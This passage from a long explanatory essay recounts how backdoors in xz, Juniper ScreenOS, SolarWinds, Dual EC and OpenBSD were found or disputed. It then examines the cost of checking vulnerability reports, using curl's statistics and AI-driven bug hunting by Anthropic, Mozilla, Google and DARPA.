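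Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reports that in August 2025, more than 16 months after the warning, 12 Debian images containing the backdoor were still available on Docker Hub. An image is a ready-made system that programmers download and often build on, so the backdoor had also spread to other publishers' images. Binarly found more than 35 affected images in all. This is a minimum, because Docker Hub holds nearly 12 million repositories and Binarly checked only a hand-made list of those likely to use Debian, leaving out images based on Fedora or openSUSE.

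None of this required new analysis. Binarly had released a free scanner for the backdoor within a day of the first warning, and by 2025 anyone could recognise a copy. The company asked Debian to remove the 12 images, and Debian declined. According to Anvilogic's *xz utils docker backdoor*, the maintainers wanted to keep them as an archive and considered the risk low, since an attacker would need the secret key and network access to a system where somebody had installed and started sshd. Binarly agreed that the practical danger was limited but still thought it wrong to leave the images up. Debian's argument is stronger for its own images, which are dated March 2024 and which few people have a reason to download. It is weaker for the images built on top of them, because four of those were still the newest version their publishers offered.

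## Why were some backdoors confirmed in hours and others disputed for years?

The people who analysed xz could compare the tampered release with a clean repository, and they could tell from slow logins when the backdoor was active. Investigators of other backdoors have often had fewer clues, and the time they needed has ranged from hours to years. An outsider reported finding a master password in Juniper Networks' firewalls within six hours. The security company FireEye took up to three weeks to trace an intruder to a backdoor in software from SolarWinds. Cryptographers suspected a random number generator called Dual EC for six years before leaked documents supported their suspicion, and nobody has settled an allegation about the operating system OpenBSD.

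### Juniper supplied a clean version

On 17 December 2015, Juniper announced that an internal review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These firewalls control access to a network and also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic as it crosses the internet. One flaw let an attacker log in as administrator, and the other let someone who could watch VPN traffic decrypt it. Juniper did not explain how either flaw worked.

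For outsiders this was a very reliable grade-two flag, because a company has little reason to invent sabotage in its own product. Outsiders had no source code, but Juniper had rebuilt several older versions of ScreenOS without the unauthorised code and changed little else, so anyone could compare a tampered version with a nearly identical clean one.

Soon after the announcement, an employee of the security company Fox-IT said that the company had found the master password in six hours. *CVE-2015-7755*, published by another security company, Rapid7, on 20 December 2015, describes a method that worked. Rapid7's researchers unpacked a tampered version of ScreenOS and the matching clean version, choosing the edition for a type of processor on which the two were easiest to compare. They then looked at the functions that handle administrator logins. In the tampered version, one of these compared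 the user's input with a piece of text, which was the password. The clean version had no such comparison. The password resembled the program's many debugging messages, so someone skimming a list of all the text in ScreenOS would probably have missed it.

Confirming the flaw was then quick, because anyone with an affected firewall could log in with any username and the password and get full control. Rapid7 also found that Juniper had listed too many versions as affected by the password, and Juniper cut the list to four.

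The six hours began with Juniper's announcement, however, and Juniper had already done the hardest part by then. The company has disclosed very little about its review, so we don't know what prompted the review or how long it took. The older of the two flaws had been in official releases for more than three years.

### The loop that never ran

The encryption flaw took longer to explain, although the visible change was tiny. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) describes how a few specialists worked on it together on Twitter. On 18 December they compared the text in the two versions and found that one very long number had changed. The numbers just before it were standard constants for an elliptic curve, a set of points that cryptographers can add and multiply using special rules.

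Researchers first wondered whether the attacker's number was a wrong coordinate for a standard point or a public key, but neither would have explained how someone could decrypt traffic as it went by. Then Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, who was reading the compiled code, found an error message containing "EC PRNG", which suggested a random number generator built on an elliptic curve. Cryptographers already suspected that one such generator, Dual EC, had a backdoor, and a page on Juniper's website confirmed that the company's firewalls used it.

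A plausible explanation had emerged in about a day, but there was a good objection to it. Juniper had written in 2013 that ScreenOS passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator. An eavesdropper needs raw output from Dual EC to exploit it, and the second generator should have made that output unusable.

Willem Pinckaers found out why the firewall was sending out raw output from Dual EC. The second generator was supposed to fill a 32-byte block in a loop, eight bytes at a time, and stop when a counter reached 32. Before the loop began, the program called another function to fetch fresh input from Dual EC. This function set the same counter to 32, so the loop never ran. It had also stored Dual EC's raw output temporarily in the same block, and the firewall sent out the block with that output still in it.

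By 22 December, five days after the announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green had described the whole mechanism on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015). Checkoway and colleagues report in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that several experienced researchers missed the bug even though they knew the function probably contained one. The loop looks correct on its own, and the fault only appears when one also reads the other function. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had not noticed that the second generator never ran.

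Checkoway and colleagues then examined dozens of ScreenOS versions from nearly a decade. They also bought a NetScreen device and replaced the suspicious number with one whose secret they knew. This let them decrypt VPN connections in three configurations, using only each connection's recorded traffic. Like the published demonstration of the xz backdoor, this proved that the mechanism worked but not that anyone had used it.

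Juniper's first repair restored its own earlier number but left both Dual EC and the broken loop in place. This undid the attacker's change, but anyone who held the secret for the earlier number could have kept decrypting traffic. Juniper removed Dual EC only in 2016, after press coverage of the research. Comparing a tampered version with a clean one locates a planted flaw very quickly, but it cannot find a flaw that is in both.

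### A second phone

FireEye initially had no reason to suspect SolarWinds. It told a House committee that in late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Such alerts are common when popular new phones come out. According to Security Affairs, someone called the employee, who had not registered a second phone.

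This grade-one flag was about an intruder, not anybody's code. More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case over the following weeks, inspecting thousands of computers for signs of the intruder. They found the earliest sign on a server that ran Orion, a SolarWinds program for monitoring networks. In an interview broadcast by the radio station KTTZ, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, recalled that they could find nothing bad on the server but thought that "something's wrong". By then they had raised the flag to grade two themselves.

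They took the software apart only at that point. Mandia said that the SolarWinds update came to 14 gigabytes and more than 18,000 files, over 4,000 of them executable, and that his analysts turned these into millions of lines of readable code. His colleague Charles Carmakal gave a much smaller figure, 50,000 lines, in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). Perhaps the larger figure covers everything they converted and the smaller one the part they read closely. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, put the core of the malicious code at 4,032 lines, which would be about 8% of the code by Carmakal's figure but at most 0.2% by Mandia's.

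FireEye's search for the backdoor took about three weeks at most. Dark Reading's *Mandia Alerted NSA on FireEye's SolarWinds Breach* (2021) reports that Mandia went to the US National Security Agency (NSA) just before Thanksgiving, which fell on 26 November. According to Krebs on Security (2020), FireEye announced its own break-in on 8 December, and SolarWinds acknowledged the backdoor on 13 December. FireEye must have found the backdoor between the phone alert and 13 December.

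Much of the effort went into deciding which code to read. "There's no magical wand where you find backdoors in software", Mandia told a hearing covered by The Record, adding that the decision to examine SolarWinds came after thousands of hours of forensic work. He also thought that most companies could not have done the analysis. That seems right, and it is worrying because SolarWinds said that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the backdoor. The attackers were unlucky that one of their targets was FireEye, whose business is investigating break-ins.

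Hardly anyone doubted that the code was deliberate, since investigators had found it while tracing a theft. Identifying who was responsible again depended on other evidence. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* mentions the type of break-in, how the intruders collected data and the keywords they searched for. In May 2022 an update to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* attributed the campaign to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

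### A secret that had to exist

The warning about Dual EC was much more precise than Juniper's announcement or FireEye's phone alert, yet people argued about it for years.

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker cannot guess. A pseudorandom number generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly uses it to calculate an output for other programs and a new secret state. Programs often send some outputs openly over the network, so an attacker must not be able to work back from an output to the state.

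Dual EC does both calculations with two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. It multiplies Q by the state to get the output, and P by the same state to get the next state. To see the danger using ordinary numbers, suppose Q is 3, P is 21 and the state is 5. The output is then 15 and the next state is 105. Someone who knows that P is 7 times Q can multiply the output by 7 to get the next state, and from then on can predict every number the generator produces.

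With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the 7 by dividing 21 by 3. Nobody has published a practical way to do the equivalent division on an elliptic curve of the size Dual EC uses. But whoever chooses the points can pick the multiplier first and use it to calculate one point from the other. The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly.

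Shumow and Ferguson presented this attack in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90* at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They pointed out that the curve's construction guarantees that a multiplier connects P and Q. They also tested the attack with their own Q, whose multiplier they knew, and in every experiment 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. This was a grade-three flag that any cryptographer could check, with a proof of concept that needed substitute constants.

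However, the two researchers said in their last slides that they could not know whether anyone had the multiplier for the official points. They were not claiming that NIST, the standards agency that had published Dual EC in 2006, had put in a backdoor on purpose. The mathematics proved that a key existed, but it could not show whether the designer had kept a copy, because that depended on what someone had done in private years earlier.

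People who accepted the mathematics could therefore still disagree about whether the weakness was a backdoor. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier on Security, November 2007) that it "can only be described as a backdoor". In the discussion at *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), one person was appalled at the NSA, while another thought this reaction unfair and a backdoor unlikely. NIST kept the algorithm. According to *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015), NIST wrote to Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

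That was a poor reason for keeping it. A spy who has the multiplier only needs to listen, which leaves no trace, so NIST would have had no evidence even if the NSA had the secret. The holder could prove they had the number by publishing it, and anyone could check it with one multiplication, but a spy agency would not do that.

Proving that the Dual EC points were safe would have been easier than proving that they hid a backdoor. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) says that the points can be chosen in a way that proves the chooser doesn't know a backdoor. The standard described a method for doing this, but apparently nobody ever used it, perhaps partly because NIST certified only products that used the original points. NIST could have settled the matter before 2007 if it had asked the NSA to prove that the points were safe, instead of asking critics to prove that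 they were not.

### What the insiders knew

NIST had received warnings before the public did. John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who helped write the standard, asked in October 2004 where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, answered that it was in essence the public key for "some random private key". Johnson wrote that one could generate Q more safely, but that the NSA had rejected the idea and he was not allowed to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later wrote that he had not understood why this was significant. Ferguson reported the attack to another standards committee in 2005, and the NSA responded that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

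Bernstein and colleagues also point to a change that NIST made to Dual EC in March 2007. In the 2006 version, a program could mix extra data into the state, which often spoiled the attack. The 2007 version added a step that made the attack work again. Officially, the step protected the current random number if somebody stole the generator's state. A simpler design would have given the same protection without helping an attacker, but committees sometimes choose the clumsier of two designs without bad intent.

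The dispute over Dual EC changed on 5 September 2013, when The New York Times, ProPublica and The Guardian published reports based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and that the agency had privately called getting the standard adopted "a challenge in finesse". In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of the company's products.

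NIST advised against using Dual EC as soon as the first reports came out. In April 2014 it dropped the algorithm from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm" (NIST, 2014). The final version, published a year later, also left it out. NIST could have given both reasons in 2007. Meanwhile, dozens of products had included Dual EC, although most used another generator by default.

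Someone still had to show that the attack worked outside the laboratory. Bernstein and colleagues helped to do this in a paper posted in April 2014. They put their own points into four widely used encryption libraries and recovered the secret state from intercepted connections, which took a small 16-processor cluster a few seconds in the easiest cases and about three hours in one of the harder ones. Although this work was already public, Richard George, a retired technical director at the NSA, said in May that he had challenged critics to choose their own points and recover the state in real life, and that nobody had done it.

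The NSA has never said whether it knows the secret multiplier. Its research director, Michael Wertheimer, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for Dual EC was "regrettable" (quoted in *The NSA, NIST and the AMS, Part II*). Reyzin (2015) and other signatories noted in a public reply that Wertheimer never directly denied that there was a backdoor. The memos, the payment and Johnson's email together make a strong case that the NSA chose the points in order to exploit them. But nobody outside the agency has produced the multiplier, so the case still depends on documents and testimony.

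### An accusation without a line number

On 11 December 2010 Gregory Perry, a former FBI consultant, emailed Theo de Raadt, the founder of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Perry claimed that the FBI had arranged for backdoors in OpenBSD nearly a decade earlier to eavesdrop on VPNs (Jackson, 2010, *Consultant Alleges FBI Had Backdoors Installed into OpenBSD*). De Raadt published the email three days later with a covering message, which was copied to another mailing list (musnt live, 2010, *OpenBSD's IPSEC is Backdoored*). The message said that some former developers and their employer had allegedly taken government money to put backdoors into the network code, "in particular the IPSEC stack", around 2000 or 2001. IPsec is a widely used method of encrypting network traffic.

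Perry's allegation named a component, which makes it slightly better than a pure grade-one flag, but the component was large and Perry didn't say what the backdoors did. Jason Wright, one of the accused developers, firmly denied the claim. A reader replied in *Allegations regarding OpenBSD IPSEC* (Kosela, 2010) that a guilty person would be unlikely to admit it in public, and that Perry should publish the code or at least point to the right part of it.

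Perry said he had meant the email as a call for an audit. Developers audited the code and found some bugs, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them was an alleged backdoor. It is hard to see how anyone could have, because the allegation gave auditors no way to tell a planted flaw from an honest mistake. Honest mistakes were bound to turn up, as they did in the recheck of the University of Minnesota's commits.

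An audit that found nothing would not have cleared the developers either. A backdoor might have been too well hidden to find, or it might have disappeared, since de Raadt noted that the code had gone through many changes and fixes in ten years. Auditors could read older versions, but Perry had not described what to look for. Large parts of the code were also in other products, and nobody could be sure which version those products were running.

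### What separated the cases

The table counts the two Juniper flaws separately, because they needed different people.

| Case | First flag | Time to confirm | Who confirmed it | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenOS password | Grade two | Six hours, by Fox-IT's account; three days to a published method | Readers of compiled code | How often attackers used it |
| ScreenOS encryption flaw | Grade two | About five days | Reverse engineers and cryptographers | Whether the broken loop was deliberate |
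| SolarWinds | Grade one | Up to about three weeks | More than 100 staff, including reverse engineers | Little about the backdoor itself |
| Dual EC | Grade three, with a test on substitute constants | The possibility at once; supporting documents after six years | Two cryptographers, then journalists with leaked files | Whether the NSA holds the secret |
| OpenBSD | Grade one, narrowed to a component | Never | Nobody | Whether there was ever a backdoor |

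The Juniper researchers were the fastest, and only they had a clean version to compare with, as McVoy had in 2003. A clean version saves more time on locating a flaw than on understanding it, so the changed number came to light within a day, but understanding the encryption flaw then took days.

Having the source code mattered less than one might expect. Anyone could read OpenBSD's source code and the full Dual EC standard, including its constants. Juniper's and SolarWinds' customers had only compiled programs, yet investigators resolved those two cases much sooner. Working from compiled code was harder and required specialists, but it added only days or weeks. The disputes over Dual EC and OpenBSD lasted longer because settling them required information that was not in the published code or standard.

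A way to trigger the flaw also helps, as long as triggering it answers the disputed question. Typing Juniper's password into a firewall settled the question. Tests on Dual EC showed just as convincingly what the algorithm allowed, but the dispute was about who had the secret. For OpenBSD, nobody could design a test.

For these five flaws, the precision of the first flag was a poor guide to how long the case would take. FireEye started with the vaguest flag but finished within weeks because the intruder had left a trail through its network. Shumow and Ferguson had to wait for a leak, even though they started with the most precise flag. Five flaws are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample, since people mostly write detailed accounts of solved cases.

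### Two changes to the same program

ScreenOS is an unusually good test of whether code can reveal intent, because two sets of changes made its encryption flaw possible. Juniper's own engineers apparently made the first set in 2008, and an intruder made the second in 2012.

Checkoway and colleagues identify five relevant changes in the 2008 release. First, Juniper introduced Dual EC. Second, it began to refill the second generator from Dual EC at every request instead of every 10,000 requests. Third, it made the loop's counter accessible to the other function. Fourth, it increased the length of the random numbers that a firewall sends openly when setting up a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs at least about 26 bytes, so the attack would have failed with the old length, and the researchers know of no security benefit from more than 20. Fifth, Juniper started to generate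 those numbers in advance. The first four changes were all necessary for the attack, and the fifth often let an eavesdropper decrypt a connection without having observed any other.

The 2012 change replaced one random-looking number with another and updated the matching self-test. The 2008 changes look far more like sabotage from the code alone. But we know the 2012 change was sabotage because Juniper said the change was unauthorised. Juniper has never disowned the 2008 changes, so we don't know whether any of them were sabotage.

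The 2008 changes could well be innocent. Generating numbers in advance reduces delays, and accidentally sharing a counter between two functions is a common mistake. The changes also weren't independent, because Juniper rewrote the generator to produce 32 bytes at a time in the same release that lengthened the numbers to 32 bytes. Multiplying their odds as if they were five separate coincidences would therefore exaggerate the case for sabotage.

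The 2012 change can even be explained as well-intentioned. A reader of Cryptography Engineering suggested that an insider might have noticed the original backdoor and replaced the number with a safe one. Juniper's repair would then have reopened the backdoor. Nothing in ScreenOS rules this out, because a safe number and a malicious one both look random. Checkoway and colleagues note that no test of the firewalls' output could have distinguished the two.

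The evidence of a break-in does contradict it. Juniper Networks (2020) told Senator Ron Wyden that an attacker, believed to be a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit", had got into its network and altered the source code. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), citing an internal document and two people involved in the investigation, reported that hackers from APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, had stolen the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer and later changed it on the server where Juniper prepared new versions. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed "malicious attacks on China in the absence of conclusive evidence".

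Outside evidence is of little use until someone connects it to the code. According to Bloomberg, Juniper noticed the 2012 break-in at the time, and another in 2014, but thought both were attempts to steal trade secrets. It had evidence of an intruder for three years without knowing that the intruder had changed anything.

Bloomberg also cites three Juniper employees and a former senior intelligence official who said that the Department of Defense had insisted on Dual EC as a condition for some contracts, and that some of Juniper's engineers were uneasy about it. If they are right, this explains why Juniper adopted the algorithm in 2008, but not why the loop that should have made it harmless never ran. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that they could not answer such questions from the compiled code, and that the answers might be in Juniper's version history, bug reports, old emails and engineers'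 memories.

Investigators can sometimes tell from the code alone that a flaw was deliberate. A master password disguised as a debugging message is hard to explain as a mistake, and so is the code hidden in xz's test files. The disguises made these flaws harder to find but, once found, easier to recognise as deliberate. A flaw made to look like an ordinary mistake, which is what the underhanded coding contests rewarded, lacks this evidence of intent. Investigators then have to ask who made the change, who approved it and what they knew at the time.

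The people who know whether a flaw was deliberate are often the ones under suspicion, and records get lost. Kelsey said NIST had trouble finding old drafts, notes and minutes when it tried to reconstruct how Dual EC got into its standard. Juniper told Wyden it was withholding details of the 2015 case for competitive reasons. The NSA told Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a report on the lessons of the case, but later said it could not find the report.

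## What does it cost to check flags when most of them are wrong?

The people who investigated ScreenOS, SolarWinds and xz each had one warning to pursue, and it turned out to be right. People who routinely check code warnings get many of them, and they have to spend time even on the wrong ones, which may be the majority.

### Thirteen hours per true find

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes to a project and 10 of them are sabotaged. A reviewer, who could be a person or a program, flags 90% of the sabotaged changes and 5% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, and the 90% is optimistic, since most people in the experiments with planted flaws caught far less than that.

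The reviewer flags 9 of the 10 bad changes and about 49 of the 990 good ones. That makes about 58 flags, of which 9 (15%) are right. If a flag takes two hours to check, it takes about 13 hours of checking to confirm each bad change.

Most of the flags are wrong even though the reviewer judges about 95% of the changes correctly, because there are 99 good changes for every bad one. Statisticians call the share of bad changes the base rate. People easily forget it when they hear that a reviewer catches 90% of sabotage. The table below changes one number in the example at a time.

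| Invented example | Flags | Right | Hours of checking per true find |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | About 58 | 9 | 13 |
| The reviewer catches all 10 bad changes | About 59 | 10 | 12 |
| The reviewer flags 1% of good changes instead of 5% | About 19 | 9 | 4 |
| Only 1 change in 1,000 is sabotaged | About 51 | 0.9 on average | 113 |

Checking time falls a lot when a reviewer raises fewer false alarms, but hardly at all when the reviewer catches every flaw. The base rate of flaws affects it most, and nobody knows that rate for sabotage.

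The average time it takes to confirm a real flaw equals the average time spent checking each flag divided by the share of flags that are right. Both numbers are hard to find for sabotage, but good figures now exist for security reports in general.

### What a report cost curl in 2025

Some of the best come from curl, a program and code library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes openly about the work. Anyone can report a suspected vulnerability, and a security team of seven experienced maintainers assesses it.

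In *Death by a thousand slops*, a July 2025 post on his blog, Stenberg writes that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Only about 5% of the reports received so far that year were genuine vulnerabilities, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 person-hours checking reports for each genuine one. These are rough estimates, and the upper end is probably too high, because a team is unlikely to spend 12 hours on obvious nonsense. Still, some of Stenberg's colleagues might have only three hours a week for curl, and a single bad report could take up all of that time.

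About 20% of the reports were "AI slop", text from a language model that the sender had apparently not checked. Many of these named a function and a well-known type of flaw, so they looked like grade-three flags, but their reasoning was wrong. If 5% of all the reports were valid, about three-quarters were neither valid nor AI slop. Stenberg called some of these "human slop" and suspected that AI had helped with many of them.

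Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve reports in one week that December through HackerOne, the website curl used to receive them. None of the twelve was confirmed, although some good reports arrived by email. He felt he had done nothing but deal with reports all week.

Curl began paying for genuine vulnerability reports in 2019 and had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities by mid-2025. The team ended the payments at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to submit unchecked chatbot output. It also moved reporting to GitHub but soon decided this was a mistake. daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards.

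### Better reports made more work

The low-quality AI-written reports then almost disappeared. In April 2026 Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that 15–16% of reports described genuine vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common. Nearly all reporters were using AI by then, and most reports were very good.

Ending the payments may have helped, but it probably wasn't the main cause. In an informal poll by Stenberg, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same change. Those projects had not all changed their rules in the same month, so better AI models are a more likely explanation.

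In the invented example, 15% of flags also happen to be correct. If the team still spent 1.5 to 12 person-hours on each report, it now needed 10 to 80 person-hours to find each genuine vulnerability, a third of what it had needed in 2025.

Yet the team had more work than ever, because it was receiving far more reports. In mid-2025 it got about two a week, and with 5% of them genuine, that meant one real vulnerability every ten weeks. By late May 2026 it was getting more than one a day, and with 15% genuine, that meant at least one real vulnerability a week. A correct report also takes longer to deal with than a wrong one. daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) lists the steps: verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a patch, find out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory, and discuss it all with the reporter and the rest of the team. Stenberg was spending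 almost all his days on this work, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours.

The curl maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. Since 26 October they have asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw, so serious ones still go through HackerOne in private. The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

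Its most detailed results come from November, when a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Each came with a reproducer, curl's word for a proof of concept. After several days of intense work, the maintainers had reached these first verdicts, which Stenberg published on daniel.haxx.se:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
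| "Just a bug", a real fault that doesn't endanger users | 36 | 80% |
| Not even a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last report recommended replacing correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the report warned about. A false alarm usually wastes only time, but a busy maintainer who trusted this one would have made curl less safe.

The email claimed that all 45 flags identified vulnerabilities. Only 5 did, so most were wrong by that standard, but 41 (91%) pointed to a real fault. In 2025 the curl team mostly had to work out whether a report described anything real, but a year later it mostly had to decide whether a real fault mattered. That decision takes more knowledge of how people use the program.

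### What experts confirmed elsewhere

Anthropic has published the largest set of figures. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and had six outside security firms check the results. For each finding, a firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a report for the maintainers.

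Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. By 2 November the model and related models had produced 37,966 candidates of all severities. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and found 6,009 (94.2%) valid (Anthropic, 2026).

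These rates are far better than curl's 5% in 2025, but humans haven't yet reviewed most of the candidates. Anthropic says human review limits the pace, but doesn't say how many hours the firms need for each finding. The reviewed findings also aren't a random sample, because the firms prioritize serious ones, so the rates for the remaining candidates may be better or worse.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2% figure counts findings as "valid" even if somebody had already reported them or they are real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. It is therefore more comparable to the 91% of curl's November reports that described a real fault than to the 11% that described a vulnerability. The two sets of figures mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

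The first scan of curl with Mythos, in May, had worse results. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but after some hours of checking, the security team confirmed only one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned. An outsider who read only the code would not have known that this behaviour was documented. The same report described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

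An engineer from the security company Trail of Bits then spent a week on curl, presumably with OpenAI's models. The work produced 22 issues, and the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

Maintainers also tend to rate findings as less severe than the model does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and the comparison covers only the small share of findings made public by about September. But the outside firms had also downgraded many findings in May, so Claude probably does overrate severity.

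Even a correct finding can waste a maintainer's time if somebody has already reported it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In its November update, Anthropic lowered its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported duplicated others it had found.

By then Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of 629 that maintainers had patched. It had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

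Google runs one of two smaller programmes. It said in August 2025 that Big Sleep, its bug-hunting agent, had found 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent reproduced each one by itself, and a human expert checked each report before it went out. The announcement did not say how many reports the experts rejected.

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, took place the same month. The organisers had planted flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' AI systems searched for them without human help. By DARPA's count, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. It also counted 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Checking was easy for the planted flaws because the organisers knew where they were and could run the inputs that the systems submitted. The other 18 had to go to the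 maintainers like any other report.

### What a proof of concept settles

The smoothest cooperation was between Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Mythos, reported a serious flaw in Firefox after twenty minutes. One Anthropic researcher reproduced the flaw on a separate machine, and two more then confirmed it. Anthropic says that by the time they had submitted it, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed Firefox. Mozilla then told Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without checking each one. Mozilla received 112 reports, which revealed 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity.

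This offer was practical for Mozilla because every report included a small test case. In a statement quoted in SC Media's *Mozilla fixes 22 Firefox vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic’s Claude AI*, Mozilla said the test cases let its security team "quickly verify and reproduce each issue". In the terms used here, these reports were grade-four flags. Reviewers can set aside a test case in minutes if it does nothing when run, whereas refuting a wrong explanation can take them hours.

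Suppose every flag in the invented example had to come with a proof of concept, and running it exposed each false alarm in ten minutes. If the nine correct flags still took two hours each, the checking time per true find would fall from 13 hours to about 3.

Mozilla later automated that part with a system in which the AI model must write and run a test case before it may report anything. Mozilla had tried older models such as GPT-4, which only read the code, but gave up because of the false alarms. With Mythos Preview, the new system found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

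Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said its AI system for finding security bugs in Firefox had produced fewer than 15 false alarms in total. The system uses a memory checker called AddressSanitizer to confirm memory errors. As he put it in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, "either you trigger Address Sanitizer or you don't". If the model doesn't trigger the checker, the system prompts it to keep working. People still had to fix the bugs the system found, and more than 100 contributed code.

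Producing a proof of concept used to take the reporter a lot of skilled work. Stenberg writes that it now takes "just a prompt or two". He asks for a proof of concept with every report, because otherwise somebody on the curl team has to write one to confirm the flaw and test the repair.

However, a working proof of concept doesn't necessarily mean that the reported flaw is a vulnerability. All 45 reports that curl received in November included one, but the maintainers judged only five to be vulnerabilities.

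Confirming a flaw doesn't show how serious it is. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it causes certain kinds of crash, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. It generally doesn't try to build an attack, because that takes time and a failed attempt could lead it to dismiss a dangerous bug. But Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn the Firefox bugs into attacks, at a cost of about $4,000. The model succeeded with two bugs, and only in a test version of the browser that lacked some of its normal protections.

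Even after seeing a working attack, developers may still have to judge how serious a flaw is in practice. On 15 September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw through which a malicious server could take over a program that used curl to upload data. The report included a ready-made test system that demonstrated the attack, and the curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. The team treated it as one of the worst in years and brought the next release forward by two weeks. But the attack depends on memory details that vary between systems, so Stenberg thinks a real attempt would most likely just cause a crash.

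A proof of concept can also rely on conditions that would never occur in real use. Most of Grinstead's few false alarms were of this type. The model had made Firefox fail by first switching on a setting meant only for testing, or by using an internal function that websites can't reach. Stenberg complains of reports that combine curl's many options in ways no real application would. The test succeeds because the program does misbehave, but someone who knows how people use the software has to decide whether the misbehavior matters.

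And, like any grade-four flag, it is no evidence of intent.

### Mistakes are not sabotage

Apart from the flaws that DARPA's organisers planted, the ones in these programmes were mostly accidents, as far as anyone knows. Some had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years. Nobody was looking for sabotage, and the published results don't cover whether any of the flaws was deliberate.

Someone checking a possible planted flaw would still have to reproduce the problem, compare it with the documentation and decide whether an attacker could use it. The hours that curl spends on a report are therefore a reasonable minimum for a sabotage flag, which also requires judging whether the flaw was deliberate. The curl team routinely works out when each confirmed vulnerability entered the code, which would help with that judgment because it identifies the commit and its author.

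The success rates are much less likely to carry over to sabotage. AI models find real faults in large programs because those programs contain many. Sabotage may be so rare that nearly every flag is wrong, as in the last row of the first table. The recheck of 435 Linux commits found no working planted flaw.

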